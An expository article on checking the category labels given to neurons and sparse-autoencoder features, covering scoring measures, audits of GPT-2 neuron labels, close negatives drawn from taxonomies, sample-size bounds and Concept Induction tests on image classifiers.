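# Testing concept-neuron labels against established taxonomies

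## What it means to say a unit encodes a category

Interpretability researchers study the internal workings of trained neural networks. They often label a single part of a network, such as a neuron, with the category it responds to, such as dogs, East Africa or mental illness. People outside machine learning had already catalogued these categories. Zoologists maintain trees of species, geographers list the countries of a region, lexicographers have sorted English nouns into kinds, and psychiatrists publish manuals of disorders. Such a catalogue, or taxonomy, can be used to check a label because it lists what belongs to the category and what lies just outside it, and its compilers drew the boundary without looking at the network.

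### Units and features

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a stretch of text, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. A neuron multiplies each number from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple function to get its activation. Feucht and Bau (2024) give a small example in *Neuron Interpretation*. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and its activation is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The function here, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero, so a second neuron in the same layer, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, has an activation of zero on the same input, which means it does not fire. In image networks, a neuron is often applied across the whole picture and produces a map of activations, which some researchers call a channel.

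The word "unit" covers all of these. For Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, a unit is any function that gives one number per input, which also lets in the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first, partly because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Write x for the activations at some layer. The SAE computes an activation for each feature i,

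f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i),

and then rebuilds x as a constant plus the sum of f_i(x) · d_i, where d_i is a direction belonging to feature i. Training penalises errors in the rebuilding and also penalises the total size of the feature activations, which drives most of them to zero on any given input. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word).

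A concept neuron is a unit that responds to a recognisable concept in its various forms. The usual example is the Spider-Man neuron in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

### How units get their labels

To label a unit, researchers run a large dataset through the network, sort the inputs by how strongly they excite the unit, and write down what the top inputs have in common. Templeton and colleagues illustrate their features with examples from the top 20. A language model now usually reads these inputs. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard pipeline, in which one model writes a description of a feature and another uses it to predict activations on new text. In one common version, the second model only has to tell strongly activating passages from random ones. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a paper on how AI agents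 use tools, treats its feature labels as "brief interpretability anchors" rather than definitive names.

The images that most excite a unit are a small and unrepresentative sample of those it responds to. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined a unit in AlexNet, an early image classifier, for which 59 of the 60 most exciting images show monarch butterflies. Earlier researchers had called a unit a detector if at least three quarters of its top 60 images showed the same category, so this unit counts as a monarch detector by their criterion. But the dataset held 1,241 monarchs, so the top 60 included only about 5 per cent of them, and 72 monarchs left the unit at exactly zero. A lower threshold catches more monarchs but also lets in more images of other things. At the threshold that best balances hits against false alarms,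 more than 99 per cent of the images above it show something other than a monarch.

Features in language models can have the same gap. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 (about 6 per cent) fired on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. These are a minority, but the researchers had already discarded most of their sample, including features that failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. The misses do not seem to be due to bad writing, because human judges found 79 per cent of the failed passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of real activating passages.

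Sometimes the label is too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature whose published description was web development instructions. Text written from that description did not activate the feature, which instead responded to material about one programming language, Dart.

### The category claim and its weaker relatives

Read literally, "this unit encodes dogs" means that the unit fires on all dogs and only on dogs. This is the category claim. Formally, for a unit with activation a(x) and a category C, there is some threshold t such that a(x) > t exactly when x belongs to C. A single dog that doesn't make the unit fire, or a single wolf that does, refutes the claim, so in practice researchers ask how closely it holds.

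Gale and colleagues applied a strict version to AlexNet, under which every member must excite the unit more than any non-member does. No unit passed. The best of them placed 8 per cent of its category above every outsider. (Earlier work had reported units that do pass, for single letters and words, in much smaller networks with a short-term memory task.)

A much weaker claim is that the unit is more active on members on average. A common index for this divides the difference between the mean activations on members and non-members by their sum. In one layer of AlexNet, 1,487 of the 2,239 units that Gale and colleagues analysed scored above 0.9 for some category, so their mean activation on members was more than 19 times that on other images. Even a score this high is not decisive. The monarch unit scores 0.92, but non-monarchs outnumber monarchs by about 580 to 1 in the dataset, so even weak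 or occasional responses to other images add up to much more than the response to monarchs.

Most SAE researchers defend an intermediate claim, that the concept is present when the unit is strongly active. Templeton and colleagues call this specificity. They had a language model grade about 1,000 activations of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature and found that the strong ones were nearly all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. They care mostly about strong activations because the largest ones have the most effect on what the model does. That is fair if the aim is to explain the model's behaviour when the feature is on, but it leaves open whether the feature fires on every instance of the concept, which Templeton and colleagues acknowledge they had trouble measuring. As a basic check, they fed in the opening sentence of the Wikipedia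 article on the bridge in several languages, and the feature fired on each.

How much it matters that a unit misses half of its category depends on how the label will be used. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature for harmful requests. Tracing its effects could show how the model handles harmful requests in general if it fires on all of them. If it fires on only an arbitrary portion, the same work explains only that portion.

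### What a taxonomy adds

A taxonomy provides a list of a category's members that existed before the test. Without one, the researcher or a language model decides which inputs count, often after seeing what activates the unit, and the choice of examples can change the score a great deal. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new activating examples for the same features from the same text, the scores on several standard measures agreed hardly better than chance from one draw to the next. A fixed list settles which dog breeds to include, for example, though someone must still choose the pictures of each breed.

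A taxonomy also supplies close negatives, which are non-members that resemble members. For "dog" these are its siblings in the tree, such as wolves and foxes. Random negatives are too easy because a unit that responds to fur will separate dogs from bridges. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured the difference for SAE labels by scoring each label against random passages and then against passages that activate a similar feature. For randomly chosen features in Gemma-2-9B, the average score fell from 0.833 to 0.675, where 0.5 is chance, and scores for the other seven models also fell. The paper used the SAE's own geometry to find its hard cases, whereas a taxonomy's siblings can be found without consulting the network.

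A unit that seems to encode dogs may instead encode a category one level down in the taxonomy, such as poodles, or one level up, such as carnivores. The taxonomy lists these alternatives in advance. If "carnivore" fits the unit's firings better than "dog", the "dog" label is wrong even though the unit fires on every dog.

Taxonomies differ in what their links mean, and a test has to account for this. In an is-a tree, each category is a kind of the one above it. WordNet, a lexical database of English, files horses under equines, so anyone who labels a unit "equine" must expect it to fire on horses. Species trees work the same way, and their sibling categories never overlap, though siblings in WordNet sometimes do. Gangemi, Guarino and Oltramari, in *Conceptual Analysis of Lexical Taxonomies*, found "chordate" and "domestic animal" side by side under "animal". A cow is both, so domestic animals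 would make bad negative examples for a chordate unit. They also found individuals filed among classes, with Palestine and Macao next to "trust territory", which is a kind of territory.

Geographic taxonomies mostly link parts to wholes. Kenya is part of East Africa, not a kind of East Africa, so an example of Kenya does not logically have to be an example of East Africa. In the same way, a picture of a wheel is not a picture of a car. The tester therefore has to decide whether "fires on East Africa" covers the name of the region, the countries within it, or scenes from any of them.

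The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) and the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD) group disorders under headings, but a case belongs to a disorder if it meets criteria such as having certain symptoms for a certain time without certain other explanations. There is no list of member cases, so the tester must write them. The criteria also show how to write close negatives, which are cases that meet every requirement except one.

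### Scoring a label

Two questions need separate numbers. The response rate is the share of the category's members on which the unit fires. Purity is the share of the unit's firings that fall on members. With A for the inputs that make the unit fire and C for the members among the test inputs,

response rate = |A ∩ C| / |C|, and purity = |A ∩ C| / |A|.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with six images: a dog, a cat, a second dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary unit fires on the first three. They then score four candidate labels for the unit.

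| Label | Members among the six | Response rate | Purity | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Response rate alone does not distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow, and purity alone does not distinguish it from "animal", which is too broad, so the last two columns combine both measures. Intersection over union (IoU) is |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|, the size of the overlap divided by the number of items in either set. F1 is 2|A ∩ C| / (|A| + |C|), the harmonic mean of response rate and purity. Since F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), the two always rank labels in the same order. Both passed the sanity checks that Oikarinen and colleagues ran on 18 such measures.

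The label "carnivore", which covers the dogs, the cat and the bear, has a response rate and an IoU of 0.75. Without the bear, it would tie with "pet" at 1 on both measures. Adding fifty flamingos would not break the tie, because neither label covers them.

Purity also depends on how common the category is in the test. Suppose a unit fires on every member of the category and on a tenth of non-members. Its purity is 91 per cent if the test has equal numbers of each, but only 9 per cent if there are 99 non-members for every member.

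Papers use the names of these measures inconsistently. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, so they call purity "recall" and response rate "precision". Gale and colleagues treat the unit as a classifier for the category and use the two words the other way round, so the monarch unit's "precision" of 0.98 is its purity on the top 60 images. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" for something close to purity, whereas in statistics it means the share of non-members that a test correctly leaves out. Tian and colleagues use "sensitivity" for a response rate on newly written text.

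### Network Dissection

Scoring units against a fixed list of concepts goes back to *Network Dissection*, in which Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled Broden, a set of images labelled to show where each of more than a thousand concepts appears. The concepts include objects, scenes, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, they set a threshold that only the top 0.5 per cent of its activations exceed, marked the image regions above it, and computed the intersection over union (IoU) of those regions with the labelled regions for each concept. If a unit's highest IoU exceeded 0.04, they counted it as a detector and labelled it with the concept that scored highest.

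An IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. If the unit's regions and the concept's regions have equal area, they can meet it by sharing less than 8 per cent of that area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the showcase units reach an IoU of only 0.3, and that few units exceed 0.04 even in the best-performing network. Gale and colleagues examined the three units with the highest scores for "bus" in three networks and found that buses made up less than three quarters of each unit's top 60 images.

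The low scores come partly from the method. A unit that may fire on only 0.5 per cent of the image area cannot score much above 0.1 for a concept that fills 5 per cent of it, even if it fires only on that concept. The units did line up with human concepts to some degree, beyond what a long list of concepts and a lenient threshold would produce for anything. When Bau and colleagues replaced the units of an AlexNet layer with random mixtures of them, which together carry exactly the same information, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. This does not show that "bus" was the right name for any particular unit, and Broden was poorly suited to settle that. A concept missing from its list could never be found, and the list was essentially flat, without the parent and sibling categories that would show a label to be too broad or too narrow.

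### Three kinds of coverage

Researchers use "coverage" for three largely unrelated quantities. One is node coverage, the share of a category's leaves (its lowest-level members in the taxonomy) on which a given unit fires. This can differ sharply from the response rate. Suppose a test contains 90 photographs of Labradors and one photograph each of ten other breeds, and the unit fires on all the Labradors and none of the others. Its response rate for "dog" is 90 per cent, but its node coverage is one breed in eleven.

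Dictionary coverage is the share of a taxonomy's categories for which at least one matching unit has been found in the whole collection, usually an SAE's features. It can be high even if each matching unit misses half of its category.

Suite coverage is the extent to which a test's inputs cover what the category claim predicts. The six animal pictures cover very little of it. They include no hamster, so "pet" and "dog or cat" both score 1. They also include no wolf, so a unit that fires on wolves as readily as on dogs would get the same perfect score.

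## Members and non-members: an audit of labels for 300 GPT-2 neurons

A test that could show a label is wrong needs both members of the category and non-members on which the neuron might fire by mistake. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, built such tests for 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The labels came from Bills and colleagues, who had used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 of the model's neurons. GPT-4 then used each label to predict the neuron's activations on ten passages, and the label's score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. About 1,700 neurons (0.6 per cent) had labels that scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues drew their 300 at random from this group, so they audited only labels with the highest scores.

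### From a label to a set of strings

The label "years between 2000 and 2003" refers to four years, but a language model receives only text, so Huang and colleagues treated the meaning of a label as a set of strings. For this label, the set contains "2000" and "2003", but also "the year before 2002" and endlessly many other descriptions. In practice, they replaced the set with a short list, such as the four numerals. They first had to decide whether to include 2000 and 2003, since English speakers do not always count the end years when they say "between", and they chose to include them.

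Write E for the strings under the label, Q for the test strings and a(q) for the neuron's activation on string q. The label is correct on this test if, for every q in Q,

a(q) > 0 exactly when q belongs to E.

This is the category claim with the threshold fixed at zero. The claim is false for a neuron that doesn't fire on "2001" or that fires on "pizza".

Huang and colleagues made a separate test set for each kind of error. For members, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fall under the label and wrote a sentence around each. Non-members are harder to choose, because almost all words and phrases are non-members and most of them don't make the neuron fire. So they searched a large corpus for text that did make it fire and asked GPT-3.5 whether each hit fell under the label. Given the label "color-related words" and a list of 20 words that included "phoenix", "silver", "grandchildren" and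 "green", GPT-3.5 picked out green, brown, silver, white and blue.

The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95 per cent valid. Most mistakes involved spelling, because GPT-3.5 does not receive text letter by letter. For labels about spelling, they used a short program instead of GPT-3.5. They discarded wrong or ambiguous sentences.

The first set measures the response rate and the second measures purity. One weakness is that GPT-3.5 chose the members, and a language model asked for examples will probably give typical ones. Twenty phrases are plenty for "days of the week" but cover very little of "names related to mathematicians, scientists, and artists".

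### What made the neurons fire

The mean response rate was 0.64 and the mean purity 0.50, for a mean F1 of 0.56. Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall. When they paired labels with random neurons, F1 was 0.00, so the labels do contain information. But on average a neuron failed to fire for more than a third of the members of its category, and half of its firings fell outside the category.

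A threshold of zero counts weak activations as firings, which lowers the purity. Someone who claims only that the concept is present when the neuron fires strongly could object to this. A higher threshold might well raise the purity, but it could not raise the response rate, because a neuron that doesn't fire on a member at a threshold of zero doesn't fire at any higher threshold either.

F1 correlated at about −0.1 with GPT-4's original score, so a higher score did not indicate a better label among the top labels in the sample. These labels all scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation, so the result does not show that the score is useless across all 300,000 neurons.

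Some of the errors suggest a better label. One neuron, labelled "days of the week", missed weekdays that did not follow the word "on", and fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed it. It seems to have responded to a grammatical position that weekdays often fill. Another neuron was labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as "negligible impact" and "drastic impact", and the neuron's activations were about as high for big changes as for small ones. At least six of the 100 labels they inspected for false firings had this problem with opposites. For example, a neuron labelled with the word "below" also fired on "above".

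Most false firings had no clear relation to the label, but they often formed a coherent group of their own, as one would expect if single neurons respond to several unrelated things. Labels about the form of words did somewhat better than the rest, with a response rate of 0.78 compared with 0.62.

Huang and colleagues also tested how well several neurons together match a label. They took the neurons whose labels were closest in meaning to that label and fitted a weighted sum of their activations. With 16 of these neurons, F1 rose to 0.73, but 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69. A fitted combination of almost any neurons could recover the category nearly as well, so we can infer little about the labelled neurons from the match.

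### Encoded and used

A neuron can respond to a concept without the model using that response. Editing such a neuron would not change how the model handles the concept. Huang and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they changed activations and observed the output.

The test needs a task that depends on the concept and that the model always gets right. Their example is a model that completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The tester runs the first prompt and records the neuron's activation, then runs the second prompt but overwrites the neuron's activation with the recorded value. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the output should switch to 2001. If the output stays at 2024, the neuron does not carry that year. The score is the share of prompt pairs on which the output changes as predicted.

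The real experiment used six common concepts, including numbers, verbs, locations and names of people. Together, the six cover about 27 per cent of all labels. Each concept had two tasks. One location task was to name a country's capital, and one number task was to convert miles into kilometres. Each test used 256 pairs of prompts.

They found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer, so they compared groups of neurons. They ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4's labels tied them to the concept and swapped the top 1 per cent, then the top 6 per cent, and so on up to all of them. As baselines, they swapped random neurons and neurons chosen because their real activations were high on the concept's words and low on others.

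On most tasks, swapping the neurons that GPT-4's labels picked out had about as much effect as swapping random ones. Neurons picked using the labels for numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than neurons chosen by their activations. Swapping every neuron had a strong effect, so GPT-2 XL was using these concepts. The effect was especially strong in the first layer, where 80 per cent of it came from the 20 per cent of neurons that best tracked the concept, which is still hundreds of neurons.

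The swap is a demanding test of a single neuron, because all the others keep the activations that go with 2023. A failure shows that the neuron cannot carry the concept alone, but it may still contribute. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, tests for necessity instead, by comparing runs with the feature switched on and off. The statistics let a researcher stop after any number of comparisons without increasing false positives, and they limit the share of false discoveries across a whole dictionary of features.

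### How a false label gets a perfect score

Huang and colleagues explain with an invented case how their results can be so much worse than GPT-4's scores. A neuron fires on "2000" and on nothing else, and its label is "year 2000 and 2001". The label is half wrong. In the original grading, five of the ten passages were the ones that excited the neuron most and the other five were random. The top five all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. Only a passage containing "2001" can expose the error, and it has to turn up among the random five. If a share n of all passages contains "2001", the chance of this is

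1 − (1 − n)⁵, or about 5n when n is small.

If "2001" appears in one passage out of 1,000, the random passages have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of including it, so the false label almost always keeps its perfect score. It would take about 3,000 random passages to have a 95 per cent chance of including "2001" at least once. If the tester draws sentences from the label's own list, half of them contain "2001", which quickly reveals the error.

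Oikarinen and colleagues later found the same weakness in a class of scoring methods. They simulated a unit that matches its concept perfectly, doubled the number of inputs assigned to the label by adding false examples, and computed the correlation on 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. The score reflected the false examples in only 23 per cent of trials when the concept appeared in 1 per cent of inputs, and in 3 per cent of trials when it appeared in 0.1 per cent. These rates are close to the 22 and 2.5 per cent chances that 25 random draws include at least one false example.

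### One level down, one level up

This simulation is one of two checks that Oikarinen and colleagues designed to test scoring measures. Both start with a unit, a label that suits it and a list of the inputs that fall under the label. In the missing-labels test, they remove each member from the list with probability one half and recompute the score. In the extra-labels test, they add random non-members until the list is about twice as long. Both changes make the list worse, so the score should fall. A measure passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90 per cent of units in both tests.

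For an ideal unit whose concept appears in one input out of 1,000, the scores can be worked out exactly.

| Measure | Correct list | Half the members removed | List doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Purity | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |

The first change does not affect the response rate, and the second does not affect purity. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the unit and the label agree, hardly changes, because nearly all inputs neither excite the unit nor belong to the category.

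Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on simulated units and on real ones from vision and language models. Five of the 18 measures passed: F1, IoU, Pearson correlation over a uniform sample, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines response rate and purity over a range of thresholds. Two gave mixed results and the other eleven failed. The most common procedure measures only purity, and it was among those that failed. In this procedure, people look at the inputs that most activate a unit and judge whether the label fits.

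Cosine similarity has a flaw that these tests do not reveal. Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in one network, which does not change what the units respond to. Cosine similarity's score for telling right labels from wrong ones then fell from 0.90 to 0.04, where 1 is perfect.

In a taxonomy, removing half the dogs is like moving down a level, from "dog" to "hound", and doubling the list is like moving up, from "dog" to "canine". Oikarinen and colleagues tested this comparison on the output neurons of an image classifier, replacing the random lists with the smallest WordNet category above the correct one and the largest category below it. IoU fell for 99.8 per cent of neurons when the label moved up and for 91.6 per cent when it moved down. Purity never fell when the label moved up. Some failing measures did better with WordNet categories than with random lists. For example,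 correlation on top and random inputs detected 70 per cent of the upward moves instead of 47 per cent. However, no measure moved from one side of the 90 per cent threshold to the other.

### Close negatives

Huang and colleagues found false firings by searching a corpus, which works only if the corpus contains them and the search reaches them. The alternative is to choose non-members that resemble members. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, did this for SAE features by selecting negative sentences that were similar to the positive ones. Automatically written labels tend to be too broad and to fail to account for features that may respond to several things. The similar negatives exposed biases in existing labelling methods that easier tests had missed. To address these problems, they wrote each label as several separate components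 and revised it repeatedly through a tree of alternatives.

Delisle and Tan used the SAE to choose up to 50 close negatives for each feature, and took all their test passages from different articles than those used to write the labels. Two language models each wrote labels, and each predicted firings from the other's labels, so neither evaluated its own.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, took close negatives from the grammar of a programming language instead. The inventory contains every element of Python 3.12 that appears as text of its own and every public built-in name. Wilam built tests for 188 of these 206 items. For a "for" loop, one set of prompts contains real loops. The other contains the same word where it does not start a loop, such as in a comment or quoted text, with a similar mix of code around it. A neuron that responds only to the word has the same average response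 on both sets, so subtracting one average from the other cancels that response. A difference between averages is weaker than a category claim, but the same choice of negatives would work for either.

Some categories have no published list of neighbours. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, examined features that seem to respond to reasoning. They inserted particular tokens into text to test whether these were enough to activate a feature. They also used a language model to search for counterexamples, both non-reasoning text written in the style of reasoning and reasoning written in another style. No feature held up as a feature for reasoning. A later version of the paper, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), concludes that in the settings it covers, sparse autoencoders can favour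 simple cues that accompany reasoning. Because a language model had to invent the neighbours, a feature that survived might have done so only because the model failed to produce the right counterexample. With a taxonomy, the tester can at least go through all the siblings.

### What it takes to refute a label

The literal category claim is too strict for real units, so a useful claim includes numbers, for example that a unit fires on at least 90 per cent of dogs and at most 5 per cent of other canines. The tester has to write down these numbers, and the activation that counts as firing, before looking at the results. Otherwise the tester could raise the threshold if wolves activate the unit, or lower it if too many dogs don't. Huang and colleagues used a threshold of zero throughout. Wilam fixed the margins for calling a response concentrated before taking any readings. Wilam also shuffles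 the labels on the prompts many times, and allows the real difference to be interpreted only if it is larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled ones.

The category also needs a fixed boundary. More than 30 per cent of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to". A similarly vague label, "mentions of pizza and related food items", could include mozzarella, all Italian food, or neither. Another label is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a neuron's failure to fire on a question mark counts against the label. A taxonomy lists each category's members, which removes most of this ambiguity. However, a defender of the label can still attribute a missed member to absorption, where a more specific feature fires in place of the general one, so the tester should decide in advance whether to accept that excuse.

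Members and siblings need separate samples because each can refute the label in a different way. Text written to fit a label tests only the members. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature with the published label "third-person singular verbs" that did not respond to text written from that label, but did respond to the word "Hates" in film titles. This refutes the label, but a good result on members would not have established it. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, compared two labels for one neuron in an image classifier, both suggested by the images that activated it most. The neuron responded to 26 per cent of images for small round whiskers and to 98 per cent for a curly dense coat. Ji and colleagues take the second figure to confirm the label. The comparison rules out the whiskers, but a neuron that responds to every kind of fur would also score highly on curly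 coats. Only images of straight-haired animals could show whether the neuron responds to curly coats in particular or to fur in general.

Random sampling rarely provides enough of either group. If a category appears in one image out of 1,000, a random set of 10,000 images contains about ten members. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far a measured score can lie from the true one. For the response rate, the error is at most

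√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

with probability 1 − δ, where n is the number of members in the test, however many other inputs there are. For purity, n is the number of firings. At 95 per cent confidence, ten members leave an error of up to 0.43, the 20 phrases that Huang and colleagues used per neuron leave 0.30, and an error of 0.10 takes 185 members. The bound is cautious, since it holds whatever the true rate is. Still, the audit's averages over 300 neurons are much firmer than its verdict on any one of them. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, the measure that settled down fastest was accuracy, which fails both of the tests for missing and extra labels.

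The calculation for siblings is slightly different because the hoped-for result is no firings at all. If a unit fires on a share p of siblings, the chance that it stays silent on all 60 tested is (1 − p)⁶⁰. For p = 5 per cent, that chance is about 4.6 per cent, so rates just below 5 per cent are compatible with no firings at the usual 95 per cent confidence. In general, if a unit stays silent on all n siblings tested, the highest compatible rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

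| Siblings tested, none firing | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If a unit fires on none of 60 siblings, that is just enough to support the claim that it fires on at most 5 per cent of siblings. Even that rate may produce too many false firings if siblings greatly outnumber members. Refuting the claim takes at least seven firings among the 60, because a unit with a true rate of 5 per cent produces six or more about 8 per cent of the time and seven or more about 3 per cent of the time. One to six firings neither support nor refute the claim.

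These figures assume that the 60 items are drawn independently from all the siblings. Six photographs of each of ten species would not meet that assumption. If the unit fires on either every photograph of a species or none, the test amounts to ten trials, and a unit that fires on a quarter of all the sibling species could still fire on none of those ten.

A test needs still more inputs when the label is the best of many candidates, since a poor label may fit the test inputs by luck. Yan and colleagues allow for this by dividing δ by the number of candidates. Choosing among 1,000 labels raises the number of members needed for an error of 0.10 from 185 to 530. Ideally, the tester avoids the problem by fixing the label first and then testing it on fresh inputs. Testing many units also gives false labels more chances to pass by luck. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-source labelling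 tools, put the cost of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features at about $1,300. If a test passes one false label in 20, about 5,000 of every 100,000 false labels in such a collection will pass.

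## Labels drawn from a class hierarchy and tested on new images

A program can use Concept Induction, a method from formal logic, to pick a neuron's label from a large hierarchy of classes. Researchers then test the label on images that were not used to pick it. A group at Kansas State University has applied the method to image classifiers since 2023.

### From activations to a label

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, trained a classifier to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathroom, highway and skyscraper. The photographs came from ADE20K, a dataset whose annotators listed the objects visible in each scene, but the classifier never received these lists. They studied the 64 neurons in the classifier's last layer before the output.

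For each neuron, the researchers ran 1,370 photographs through the network and noted the highest activation. Photographs that reached at least 80 per cent of this maximum became positive examples, and those that reached at most 20 per cent became negative examples. Neuron 1 had a maximum of 10.90, so its positive examples had activations of at least 8.72 and negative examples at most 2.18.

The next step was to link the photographs to a hierarchy of about 2 million classes built from Wikipedia. If the annotators had listed a door, the photograph was an example of the class "door", provided that the two names matched exactly. A reasoner called ECII then searched for a class that contains the positive examples and excludes the negative ones. It could also combine classes, as in "footboard and chain". It ranked the candidates by coverage:

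coverage = (positives inside the class + negatives outside it) / all examples.

For neuron 1 the best candidate was "cross_walk", with a coverage of 0.994.

Coverage is accuracy on the selected photographs, so when negatives greatly outnumber positives, even a class that contains none of the photographs scores highly. The best label for every neuron that fired at all had a coverage above 0.96. One of these labels, "paper towels and jar", scored 0.999, but its neuron fired on none of the new images for that label. The evidence for a label therefore has to come from the new images.

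### The test on new images

Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for each label and set aside a fifth of the results for a statistical test. They counted a label as confirmed if its neuron fired on at least 80 per cent of the remaining images, "regardless of how much or how often it activates for non-target images". Neuron 1, labelled "cross_walk", fired on 165 of 186 images for that label (88.7 per cent) and on 28.9 per cent of the images retrieved for other neurons' labels. The researchers confirmed labels for 20 neurons. Another 30 neurons fell short of the 80 per cent threshold, and 14 never fired.

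The paper gives the threshold for firing as 80 per cent of the neuron's maximum, but its reported averages are too low for this to be right. If 43 of the 47 crosswalk images set aside for the statistical test had reached that threshold, 8.72, the mean activation across all 47 would be at least 7.98, but the reported mean is 4.17. A follow-up paper, *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024), gives many of the same percentages for activations above zero. "Firing" in these studies therefore seems to mean any positive activation.

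The Mann-Whitney U test ranks all the images by activation and checks whether the label's images rank higher than chance would explain. Of the 20 confirmed labels, 19 passed. The exception was "building", whose neuron fired on 81 per cent of building images and 73 per cent of other images.

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different classifier and ten kinds of scene from another dataset, SUN2012. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of these passed the Mann-Whitney test. They conclude that the method transfers to new data, and it does produce labels at a similar or better rate, but some of the confirmations are fragile. On the images set aside for each label, about 20 per label, five of the 32 neurons fell below the 80 per cent threshold used to confirm them.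 Four of those five are among the 29 that passed the Mann-Whitney test.

### What the confirmation rule lets through

The 80 per cent rule sets a minimum response rate but no limit on false firings, so a neuron that fires on every image would pass with any label. Some real neurons come close to this. Neuron 18 in the ADE20K classifier passed with the label "slope", at a response rate of 92 per cent, and with the label "dining" from a rival labelling method, at 93 per cent. It also fired on roughly 70 per cent of the other images in both tests. Response rate alone is also one of the measures that failed the sanity checks of Oikarinen and colleagues.

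Purity also depends on how common the category is. Let r be the share of members on which the neuron fires, f the share of non-members on which it fires, and p the share of all images that are members. Then

purity = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

One of the SUN2012 neurons labelled "snowy_mountain" fires on 95 per cent of snowy mountains and 52.6 per cent of other images. If 5 per cent of images show snowy mountains, a set of 10,000 images contains 500 of them, and the neuron fires on 475. It also fires on about 5,000 of the other 9,500 images, so only about 8.7 per cent of its firings are on snowy mountains. For that share to reach half, the neuron would have to fire on no more than 5 per cent of other images.

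The same assumption gives these figures for other confirmed neurons:

| Label | Dataset | Fires on members | Fires on others | Purity at 5% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open fireplace and coffee table | ADE20K | 88.5% | 16.4% | 22% |
| dishwasher | SUN2012 | 96.2% | 24.6% | 17% |
| crosswalk | ADE20K | 88.7% | 28.9% | 14% |
| snowy mountain | SUN2012 | 95.0% | 52.6% | 9% |
| central reservation | ADE20K | 95.5% | 85.0% | 6% |

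The neurons in the first two rows are the best confirmed in their respective studies. The last neuron is barely more informative than picking images at random, which would give a purity of 5 per cent. A category may make up more or less than 5 per cent of images. If one image in ten showed a snowy mountain, the snowy-mountain neuron's purity would be 17 per cent.

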